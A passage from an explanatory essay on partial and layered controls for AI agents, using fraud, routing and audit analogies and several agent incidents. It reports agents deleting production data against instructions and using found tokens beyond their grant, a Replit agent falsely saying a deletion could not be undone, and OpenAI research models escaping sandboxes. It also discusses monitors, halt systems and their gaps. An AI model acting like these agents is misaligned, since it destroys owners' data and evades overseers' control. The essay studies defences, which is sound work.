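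Upgrades could even harm a network that had not upgraded. In one simulated case, a Polish internet provider was safe until its supplier upgraded and switched to a longer, validated route. The false route was then shorter, so the Polish provider chose it. A neighbour's upgrade helped more often than it caused this kind of harm.

These results come from simulations of only one type of attack, but a refund gateway that lets calls through unchecked when it is slow or down has the same weakness. Partial coverage also protected upgraded targets well in the simulations when upgraded networks always put security first. On average, about 97% of networks could still reach an upgraded target during an attack, because upgraded networks didn't abandon their safe routes.

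Origin validation is still incomplete. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era*, report that registered authorisations covered 57.1% of routable IPv4 addresses by March 2025, but that studies had found only hundreds to thousands of networks, out of more than 77,600, that checked announcements against the register. They cite an estimate that even if 60% of networks made this check, 40% of attacks on a smaller block within a target's addresses would succeed.

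Their main finding is that partial deployment can hide an attack from its victim. Suppose a network's neighbour validates origins and discards a false announcement. The network never receives the announcement, so its routing records look normal. But if its traffic passes through a network further along that accepted the false route, the traffic still goes to the attacker. Chen and colleagues estimate that 14.1% of attempts at this kind of hidden diversion would succeed. They stress that the same diversions would be possible without validation, but the victim would be more likely to notice them. A gateway log could mislead the refund agent's owner in much the same way, because it would omit the script's refunds and so show nothing suspicious.

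### Chip cards and the fraud that moved

Payment cards offer real loss figures. A thief can copy a card's magnetic stripe, but a chip generates a new code for every payment, so a copied code is useless. In October 2015, American card networks pushed shops to accept chips by shifting liability for counterfeit fraud on chip cards to shops without a chip terminal.

Visa (2019) reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87% at merchants that had completed the chip upgrade, and by 62% across all US merchants. About 80% of shops accepted chips by that June. If those shops had accounted for 80% of counterfeit fraud before the change, an 87% reduction there would have cut the total by about 70%. The actual reduction could have been smaller because counterfeiters moved to shops without chip terminals, or because those shops had more than their share of fraud from the start, and Visa's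 figures don't show which. Petrol stations, for example, did not become liable for counterfeit fraud until October 2020.

Card chips don't protect payments made online or by telephone, where a thief needs only the card's details. In a Federal Reserve report, *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018) found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016. Remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so total card fraud increased.

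Some of the rise in remote fraud happened because people spent more online. The fraud rate for remote payments rose from 15.45 to 18.71 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the money spent. Together with the fraud totals, these rates imply that remote spending grew by about 11%. At the 2015 rate, that growth would have added about $0.4 billion of fraud. The other $0.8 billion came from the higher rate and nearly equals the $0.77 billion fall in in-person fraud. On these numbers, it looks as though almost all of the fraud that chips prevented moved online.

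That conclusion is probably too strong, because remote fraud rates were rising before chips became common. Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (2025) that the remote fraud rate for debit cards on networks such as Visa and Mastercard rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, and by less than 2 points over the next two years. If the rate for all cards would have kept rising at the earlier debit pace, about $0.5 billion of the 2016 increase remains unexplained. Displacement may account for that, but so may better methods of online theft. Gerdes and colleagues themselves warn against drawing much from two years of data.

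Remote fraud rates rose sharply in many other countries just after they adopted chips. Hayashi suggests that the United States avoided this partly because its companies already had fairly good tools against online fraud. The other suggested reason, which is less encouraging, is that American thieves had less need to move online because they could still commit fraud in shops.

Cards kept their magnetic stripes so that a payment could go through if the chip failed. A thief can copy a stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and a terminal that can't read the chip may accept the stripe. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) reports that the counterfeit fraud rate on the larger debit networks fell from 9.0 basis points in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, but was back at 9.1 by 2021. By 2022, nearly 90% of in-person spending on ordinary debit cards used the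 chip. So coverage was high by the usual measure, but counterfeit fraud took as large a share of spending as before. Visa's figures look much better, but they stop in 2019 and seem to include credit cards, so they don't contradict Hayashi's.

Hayashi's *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (2026) finds that the counterfeit fraud rate on those networks fell to 8.0 basis points in 2023, while remote fraud rates continued to rise.

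Like the magnetic stripe on a payment card, the refund agent's old script is the kind of route teams often leave open in case the new one breaks. Few legitimate payments use the old route, so it is easy to ignore in a coverage report and attractive to a thief.

### Why three layers can be worth little more than one

Adding layers looks like a cheap way to make up for an imperfect control. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. Suppose instead that a tenth of each layer's failures have a single shared cause that defeats every layer at once. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and the usual way to estimate its effect is the beta-factor model. If *p* is the failure rate of each layer and β the share of its failures with the common cause, three layers all fail at a rate of about

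β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)<sup>3</sup>

With *p* = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the three layers together miss about 1.1% of attacks, roughly eleven times what they would miss if they failed independently. The shared cause accounts for misses on 1% of attacks, and independent failures for only 0.07%. A fourth layer would barely help, because the shared 1% would remain. Reducing β to 0.02 would cut the total to about 0.3% without another layer.

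In layer of protection analysis, chemical plant engineers start with an event that could lead to an accident, such as a faulty sensor letting a tank overfill, and multiply its frequency by the chance that each protective layer fails. They count a layer only if it works independently of the original fault and of every other counted layer. An alarm that relies on the faulty sensor is therefore not counted, however reliable the alarm is. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in such plants, requires designers to assess whether a single cause could make several layers fail. It also limits how much protection they can claim from the plant's ordinary control system, because that system was not built to safety standards and may itself have caused the problem.

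An analysis of the refund agent could start with an email that misleads the model. It would count a limit inside the payment service in full, because the limit works even when the model is misled. It would not count a clerk's approval based on the agent's summary, because the misled agent wrote that summary. If the clerk read the order record instead, the approval would count as a separate but imperfect layer.

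Layers around an agent often have more in common than a diagram of them suggests.

| Shared element | Layers that depend on it | Failure that can defeat them together |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Injection filter, action monitor and the agent itself | An email that models of this kind tend to misread |
| Credentials | Gateway, approval step and log | A stolen key that can change the settings of all three |
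| Log source | Anomaly detector, log reviewer and monthly report | A refund that never enters the gateway's log |
| Administrator | Every control that one person manages | A mistaken or dishonest change to the settings |

The owner can separate most of these with ordinary administration, although the models are harder to separate. For example, the owner could give the log its own account and compare the gateway's refunds with the payment service's records. That comparison would also reveal the script.

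### Do different models make different mistakes?

Yang measured this directly for controls on agents. The study tested the fixed rules described earlier and four language-model judges on 560 actions that a control should have blocked. Three of the judges were Claude models from Anthropic, and the fourth was OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Two of the Claude judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their mistakes had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. So when one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. In the beta-factor model, that is a β of roughly 0.46, far above the 0.1 in the example. The fixed rules missed 13.4% of the actions, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these judges, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

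The rules match patterns in text, so it makes sense that they fail on different actions from the judges. Yang claims only that the test detected no link between their failures, which is weaker than showing that none exists. The combined figure is also based on only seven missed actions.

Buying the second judge from another company may not help much. GPT-5.5 seemed somewhat more independent of the Claude judges at first, but about half of that advantage disappeared when Yang changed how the test counted requests for human review. GPT-5.5 flagged 47 of the 560 actions for human review. If the reviewer stops all 47, it misses 1.4% of the dangerous actions, but if the reviewer lets them all through, it misses 9.8%. Given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved, an owner shouldn't assume the lower figure. A fifth judge from a third company, DeepSeek, showed no clear advantage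 either.

Research on language models in other tasks is divided on whether models from different developers share fewer errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, shared substantially more errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one, and that the best combination mixed leading commercial models with openly available ones. A second supplier might therefore help, but an owner should test the pair before relying on it.

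A bigger concern is that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found. Replacing both the filter and the monitor with better models could therefore leave each with fewer misses but a larger share of them in common.

Nobody knows exactly why the judges fail together. Some actions may be hard for any judge to recognise as dangerous. Yang estimates that this difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the excess shared misses, depending on how the analysis measures difficulty. A wrongful refund that gets past both judges costs the company the same amount whatever the cause.

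Yang's results also show that testing each layer separately can mislead. Adding a pack of rules for cloud systems cut the rule set's own misses by a fifth, but the pack caught nothing that had got past any combination of three judges. The stack as a whole was therefore no better. The owner of the refund agent would learn more by running the same test cases through every layer and counting how many get past all of them.

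### When partial controls are still worth having

Much of the harm agents do involves no attacker. An agent might misread a price, or refund an order twice because the payment service was slow to reply. No one directs such mistakes toward the weakest route, so *d* is close to zero, and a control with 80% coverage and 95% effectiveness can remove about three quarters of the harm. Yang's tests fit this case best, because nobody adapted the dangerous actions to get past the controls. For accidents, fixed rules and a model judge together look like a good combination in areas the rules cover.

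Agents can cause displacement themselves, though, when they look for another way to finish a task after a refusal. If the refund agent can run programs on the company's servers, it might find and use the old script, even if no one intends harm. The owner can reduce this risk by removing tools the agent doesn't need and passing refused refunds to a person.

Partial controls also stop some attackers, because many will not know that the script exists and some will give up after a refusal. The chip-card figures suggest that a control can reduce one kind of fraud for several years before criminals fully exploit the gaps. A company could use that time to close them, although American card issuers still had magnetic stripes on their cards years later.

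The refund agent's owner therefore needs separate estimates for accidents and attacks. For accidents, the owner can estimate *c* reasonably well from past losses on each route, and the formula then gives a fair idea of what remains. For attacks, the owner should assume that a determined attacker will find the script, and should estimate how much the attacker could pay out with its key before anyone noticed.

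## What has happened when controls were added to agents already in use?

In April 2026 a coding agent found a key much like the old script's and used it to delete a company's live data. The company's hosting provider then changed how deletion works. Replit, Amazon and OpenAI also changed the controls around their agents after something went wrong. In all four cases it is fairly clear what failed and what the company added, but much less clear how well the additions have worked.

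### Replit's separate databases

Replit lets people build an app by describing it to a coding agent. In July 2025, the agent could change a customer's live data because Replit used the same database for previewing, testing and running an app, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr.AI, was building an app this way and had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent deleted data from his production database, which serves the live app, and then wrongly told him that he could not undo the deletion. A backup existed, and The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin later said that the app was only a demo, although the deleted data was real, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work.

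After Replit's AI agent deleted a company's live database, chief executive Amjad Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces his post. The agent would work on the development database, and the production database would hold customers' live data. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit applied the split to all new apps and that developers had to move changes into production by hand. Replit says the two databases have also run on different companies' infrastructure since December 2025.

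This closes the route that the agent took in July, since its commands now reach only the development copy, however badly it misreads an instruction. But Replit's documentation describes another route that is still open. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies any changes in the structure of the development database to the production database, including deleted columns and tables. If the agent deletes a table of customers while tidying up, and the user publishes without noticing, the live table and its contents presumably disappear too. Masad's "categorically" is therefore right about the agent's own commands but too strong for what can follow from its work. The user's decision to publish has become a human approval step, with the usual weaknesses of such steps.

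One customer's complaint provides some evidence that separating the development and live databases works. *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a post on Replit's user forum, describes the customer's months of trying to teach the agent that the two databases are separate. The agent kept assuming that they were the same, as they had been in July 2025, and wrote data to the development database that would never reach the live app. The mistake did not affect the live data. A written reminder would have failed, since the customer had documented the arrangement in every way they could think of.

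That is only one customer, and none of these sources compares the number of deletions before and after the change, so the argument for the separation is based mostly on how it works.

### Kiro and Amazon's second reviewer

Amazon's engineers use its coding agent, Kiro, on the systems behind AWS. Employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions as the engineer, according to a repost of the newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

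In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro make changes to AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* cites a report that Kiro deleted and recreated part of the environment it was working in. Cost Explorer was disrupted in one region of mainland China for about 13 hours.

Amazon disputes the newspaper's explanation and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), in a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. It argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool. The engineer had broader permissions than expected. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that, according to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon calls the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

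These accounts of the December event conflict less than they seem to, because the newspaper describes what the agent did and Amazon explains why it was able to do it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but that doesn't show a person would have chosen to.

Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and, as The Decoder reports, trained its staff. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval for their changes, although AWS normally requires it. A second reviewer is an ordinary remedy for user error, so The Decoder seems a little unfair when it says the new measures fit poorly with Amazon's claim that this was simply user error. But if the cause was a role with too many permissions, as Amazon said, review will fix it only if the reviewer examines the role. Otherwise someone has to reduce the role's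 permissions.

The new rule stops an engineer and an agent from changing a production system without a second person's approval. How much that helps depends on what the second person approves. If they approve access at the start of a task, they may never see the agent's later command to delete something. If they approve every change, they face the kind of constant requests that wore down Anthropic's testers.

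Amazon has not published results showing which of these happened. Its retail side later adopted a similar rule requiring senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, another reposted Financial Times report. Amazon described the meeting behind the rule as part of normal business. Because the retail side is a different part of the company, its adoption of the rule is not evidence that the AWS rule failed or worked.

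### PocketOS and Railway's delayed deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a programming tool whose built-in agent was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system. According to Crane, quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database, it encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a storage disk in the cloud. It found a token intended for another purpose, which turned out to allow any operation in Railway's programming interface, including deletion. With a single call that took nine seconds, it deleted the production database and the backups stored with it. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume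 deletes all its backups, as the technology site Botcrawl notes, but many customers would expect backups to survive such a deletion.

The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS ran on an old backup with large gaps until Railway recovered the data.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane emphasizes the agent's written "confession", which listed the safety rules it had broken. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted. It is somewhat better evidence that the rules were in the model's input, and if they were, they did not prevent the agent from breaking them.

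Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway responded by broadening its 48-hour delayed delete, which gives customers time to reverse a deletion before it becomes permanent. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, wrote that the delay would now also apply to deletions made through the programming interface. Railway therefore already had a suitable control, but it evidently didn't cover the route by which PocketOS lost its data.

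The delay is a good, simple control because it doesn't depend on judging whether a deletion is sensible. It works the same way whether the caller is a thief or an agent or tired employee making a mistake. But it protects only against the deletion of a volume. Someone with an equally powerful token could still copy the data or delete records inside the database. Somebody also has to notice the deletion within 48 hours. PocketOS noticed quickly because its customers could no longer work, but a company might not miss a deleted archive for months.

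Railway recovered the PocketOS data before it announced the change, so the recovery is not evidence that the new delay works. But it shows the value of being able to reverse a deletion. Railway could measure the delay's benefit directly by counting the deletions made through the interface that customers cancel within the two days.

The company that controlled the storage made the change, and Tom's Hardware found no comparable announcement from Cursor or Anthropic. For the refund agent, the equivalent company would be the payment service, which could delay all large refunds by a day, including those from the old script.

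### OpenAI's containment and halt system

OpenAI's incidents are informative because the company added controls to systems that were already running, had another failure a few weeks later, and published details of both. However, the incidents involved unreleased research models, so they are not quite cases of agents in ordinary use.

The models could run code and use tools during training and testing, in environments meant to keep them off the internet. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, models got around those restrictions and broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

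According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused research runs that could execute code or use online tools, and examined each before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It began to require stronger sandboxes, and it designed new network controls so that one compromised program could not by itself open a path to the internet.

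OpenAI also changed its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It introduced a version of the staged checks described earlier. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. An outside review published in October found gaps in what the company's internal monitoring had covered in July, and OpenAI has extended it since then.

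On 20 September, about a month after the announcement, a research model found a gap in the network filtering and sent a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

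OpenAI's added controls have been tested more publicly than those of the other companies, with mixed results. The monitoring worked well, but the containment did not. OpenAI had said in August that it had only started to put the new requirements in place, so this environment may not have had all of them. The worst failure was in the link between the alarm and the shutdown, because it wasted most of the benefit of early detection.

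OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it added blocks at two independent layers. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company told the Associated Press it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

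In October the company went further and ended internet access during the training of its most advanced models (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). This is easier to check than a filter because, if training needs no outside connection, any connection is a sign of trouble. A filter has to separate permitted from forbidden traffic, and one wrong setting can let something through.

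OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes three barriers that now surround the company's research models: a sandbox that limits permissions, a virtual machine that separates the work from the computer it runs on, and a boundary around the whole cluster of computers. 日本時事新聞 reports that teams of the company's strongest models continually try to get out. Their success rate would be very useful evidence if OpenAI published it.

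The company also replaced the shutdown arrangements. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the service that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room goes down, the models' output stops.

The 35 seconds are counted only from the decision to stop the agent. In September, about 18 minutes passed before a person was looking at the alert, and the run continued for another 150 minutes. With a working halt system and an instant decision, the total would have fallen from 168 minutes to about 19. But no halt system could have shortened the first 15 minutes, and the agent at PocketOS did its damage in only nine seconds.

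Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI warns outside developers that after a safety alert that it has paused a request, they should still check whether the work stopped and what happened before it did.

The ban on internet access also applies only during training. Before a new model is released, OpenAI's employees use it for ordinary work, with access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring. The September fixes therefore provide fairly strong assurance during training, but weaker assurance afterwards.

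### OpenClaw and LiteLLM

NVIDIA and others have built sandboxes around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. A sandbox blocks several routes to harm at once, but it protects much less against misuse of access that the user grants on purpose. If a user lets the agent answer their email, an instruction planted in a message could still make it send a harmful reply from inside the sandbox.

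Attackers can also target the added layer itself. In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a software package that many companies use to route traffic between their applications and language models. Routing everything through one package lets a company manage its keys, spending limits and logs in one place, but it also makes the package an attractive target. As with Capital One's firewall and CrowdStrike's update, the problem began in a component that companies had added themselves.

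Adding more rules inside such a router would not help, because they would run in software the attacker had altered. The router's owner needs the same limits on permissions and updates that were needed in the earlier failures, and should also practise replacing the router's keys quickly.

### Did removing a capability work better than watching the agent?

The four main cases involved quite different kinds of addition.

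| Case | Main addition | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A separate production database | Direct changes to live data by the agent | A user publishes a harmful change to the database's structure |
| Kiro | Review by a second person | Changes to production by one engineer and an agent alone | The reviewer approves something without understanding it |
| PocketOS | A 48-hour delay on deletions through Railway's interface | Immediate, permanent loss of a volume | Theft or corruption of data, or a deletion that nobody notices |
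| OpenAI | Offline training and a central halt system | Internet access during training, and slow shutdowns | Damage before the alarm, or during later use with internet access |

Lemkin's code freeze and PocketOS's safety rules were instructions to a model, and in both cases the agent deleted the data despite them. Kiro's default of asking for permission also failed to prevent the disruption at Amazon. Replit's separation of databases, however, protected live data even when the agent had completely misunderstood the arrangement.

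OpenAI had tried to remove its models' access to the internet, but models got out anyway, in July and again in September. OpenAI discovered the second escape through monitoring. Removing a capability therefore protects well only if the removal is complete, and monitoring is one of the few ways to find out that a route is still open. Monitoring looks much weaker as the main defence when the harm is fast and permanent. An alert within 15 minutes would not have helped PocketOS unless someone could reverse the deletion.

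Railway's delay falls between the two. The agent can still request a deletion, but nothing irreversible happens for two days. This suits companies that can't remove the capability because their agents sometimes have good reasons to delete things or refund people.

Owners can also change the agent itself. In July 2026 OpenAI paused internal use of a model that worked on its own for long periods, after finding that it was worse at remembering instructions in long sessions. OpenAI trained the model to remember them better and added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. If the alarm was false, the user can let the work continue. Because OpenAI changed the model and the monitoring together, it would be hard to tell from the model's later behaviour how much each change contributed. Most owners of legacy agents rent their models and could add only the monitor.

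Public incidents are a poor sample for comparing these approaches, though. Suppose 90 companies rely on instructions and 10 have separated their databases, and a tenth of each group suffers a serious deletion in a year. Newspapers would report nine failures of instructions and one failure of separation, even though the two controls were equally good. Because instructions are easy to add and almost everyone uses them, they would feature in most incidents whatever their quality.

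A quiet period after a fix is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a company has a serious deletion once every two years on average, and deletions happen independently, the chance of none in the next year is *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 61%, even without a fix. Companies add controls just after something unusually bad has happened, so things will often seem to improve even if the controls do nothing. OpenAI's newest arrangements have been public for less than three weeks, which is far too short to judge them by the absence of another escape.

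Publicity distorts the sample further. Lemkin and Crane run companies and described their losses in public posts that the press picked up. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, the customer johanstivenrengifo reports that Railway's own agent deleted a database and its disk after being asked only to analyse a connection error. The disk held about 400 megabytes of production database backups. The thread has no replies and is marked as solved. There may be many losses like this one, and nobody can say which controls the affected customers had.

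OpenAI's record probably looks worse than it should for a similar reason. A company that looks for failures and publishes them will appear less safe than one that does neither. Any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for publication, and the company says it also searches for incidents itself. The Kiro disruption, by contrast, became widely known because employees talked to a newspaper.

The argument for removing capabilities is therefore stronger than the statistics behind it. An agent without a key to the live database can't delete it, whatever its instructions are, and in a few cases removing capabilities has worked as expected. The owner of the refund agent can check whether it can still issue refunds, without waiting for a loss, by trying to issue a small one through every key and tool the agent can reach.

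## When do added controls become compliance theatre?

Suppose an auditor asks the refund agent's owner about the gateway. The owner shows an invoice, a configuration file and a dashboard with every indicator green, and the auditor marks the control as passed. The invoice and dashboard would look the same if a fault were letting every refund through.

Compliance theatre means controls and documents that satisfy a check without materially reducing the risk. A practical test is to ask whether a control would pass its check just as easily if it did not work. If it would, passing is no evidence that the control works.

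### How much should a pass change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, puts a number on the test:

P(works | pass) / P(broken | pass) = [P(works) / P(broken)] × [P(pass | works) / P(pass | broken)]

The last fraction is the strength of the evidence. If it equals 1, a pass should leave the auditor as confident as before. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the gateway works. A working gateway always passes an inspection of its configuration file, and a broken one passes 95% of the time because most faults are elsewhere. A pass therefore raises the auditor's confidence from 50% to 51%. If the auditor instead submits a forbidden refund, a working gateway refuses it 99% of the time and a broken one refuses it 5% of the time, so a refusal raises the auditor's confidence from 50% to 95%.

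The test shows that the audit provides no evidence that the gateway works. The gateway may still work perfectly, and showing that it does nothing would take a better check.

### Schneier and Power on reassurance

The security writer Bruce Schneier coined the phrase "security theater" in 2003, according to Popik's *Security Theater*. Schneier uses it for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. His example in Mother Jones' *Bruce Schneier on security theater vs. real security* is the guard who checks that everyone entering an office building has a photo ID. An intruder can have one too, so the check stops almost nobody.

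In *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier (2009) blames fear for much of this, because frightened people want to see their leaders do something. He points out that the best defences against terrorism, such as investigation and intelligence, are largely invisible. The refund agent's owner faces a similar temptation, because a new monitoring product comes with a dashboard to show the board, while revoking the old script's key would leave nothing to show.

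Schneier's *In Praise of Security Theater* defends some theatre. It argues that a reassuring measure can bring people's feelings closer to the truth when they are more afraid than the facts justify, for example when they hand a newborn to hospital staff. That defence doesn't apply to a company that is already too confident about its agents.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power explained how theatre can arise without anyone intending to deceive. He argued that auditors can rarely observe an organisation's work directly, so they inspect its system for controlling the work, including its written procedures and sign-offs. Organisations respond by producing more of what auditors can inspect. The audit becomes a ritual when people are reassured simply because it took place, regardless of what it could have found. When an audited organisation fails, the usual response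 is to demand more auditing.

Power described two ways audits can go wrong. A compliance department may keep the auditors satisfied while everyone else works as before, or staff may start working to satisfy the audit at the expense of their real job. He drew mostly on British public services and accounting, and his argument doesn't address how often these failures happen.

### When the audited company pays the auditor

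TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites could display to reassure visitors. The seal is informative only if trustworthy sites receive it more often than untrustworthy ones. Edelman (2009) derives this condition from Bayes' rule in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* and tests it on about half a million popular websites.

Edelman measured trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the messages sent to it. It also downloaded each site's programs, installed them on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

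Of 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 13,148 (2.5%) of the 528,457 sites without it. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less for having the seal. The result held when Edelman controlled for popularity and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

TRUSTe relied heavily on what applicants reported about themselves. It charged sites up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from those it turned away. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints since January 2003, none of which had led TRUSTe to require a member to change anything.

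When an early version of the study circulated, TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides may have been right, because they were measuring different things. TRUSTe's rules required a site to disclose how it used personal information, but did not limit how much email it could send. Maxmoolah.com, a certified site, had a privacy policy that allowed it to share addresses, and a single test address given to it received 485 emails a week. It could satisfy the rules and still appal the people the seal was supposed to reassure. Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which is a reason for some caution, but his measure is much closer to what visitors cared about.

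The FTC (2015), the American consumer regulator, later alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and called the problems isolated. If the allegation is correct, visitors had no way to tell which sites TRUSTe had re-examined.

A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, seemed to do better. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory complaint-handling record. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 expected at the average rate for other sites. The numbers are small, and the difference was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine later closed its privacy seal to new applicants, apparently because few sites had joined. A demanding auditor can lose business to a lenient one when the audited company chooses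 and pays its auditor.

A current dispute over Delve, an American start-up, concerns the same incentive. Delve sells software that helps companies obtain compliance reports, including SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls. Business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report before they buy. According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, an anonymous writer who claimed to be a former client accused Delve in March 2026 of generating fake reports.

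The accusation draws on a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft reports. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, the writer alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports used the same template, and that the auditors' conclusions were filled in before clients submitted any evidence. A shared template is weak evidence on its own, since honest SOC 2 reports share a lot of standard wording. Conclusions written before the evidence would be far more serious, because a report would then be the same whether or not the client's controls worked.

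In a statement on 4 April, summarised by Infinity Compliance, Delve said that "ongoing cybersecurity and forensics investigations" had prevented it from commenting earlier. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that Delve's chief executive called the source a hacker, and also mentions a class action. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, and Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar confirmed that the two had "parted ways", according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. None of these accounts describes a ruling by a court or regulator, so the accusation of fraud remains an allegation.

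### Target's certificate and the ignored alarms

An honest check can also miss the behaviour that matters. On 20 September 2013, the security company Trustwave certified that the American retailer Target complied with the payment card industry's security standard, as Target's finance chief told the Senate (Mulligan (2014), in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan*). Less than ten weeks later, thieves began stealing card data from Target's tills, eventually taking the details of about 40 million cards.

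Target's detection software worked, but the company's security team did not react to the alerts. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which relies on press reports and outside analyses, recounts that the software raised urgent alerts each time the intruders installed a program for moving the stolen data out. The software could also have deleted these programs automatically, but the team had not enabled this feature. Target learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December.

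An assessor in September could confirm that Target had the software and a procedure for alerts, but the same would be true of a company whose staff ignored every alert. Planting a harmless test program without warning would have shown how the staff responded.

One breach doesn't prove that the whole standard is theatre. Some of its requirements surely make theft harder, such as a second proof of identity for anyone who connects remotely to a payment network. To judge the standard fairly, someone would have to compare breaches at similar retailers with and without certificates. Outsiders couldn't do that, because the card networks kept the lists of merchants and their assessors private.

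Target told investors that it expected to be found non-compliant after all, since companies that suffer breaches almost always are. If the industry withdraws certification after every breach, no breached company counts as certified, so a breach can never show that a certificate was wrong.

### When the audited company chooses the scope

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to pay for a yearly independent audit of bias by race and sex, publish a summary and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a dedicated job seeker might. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

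The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides whether its own use is covered, and outsiders can't check. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The paper calls a missing audit "null compliance" because it might mean that the employer broke the law or that it had no tool that the law covers.

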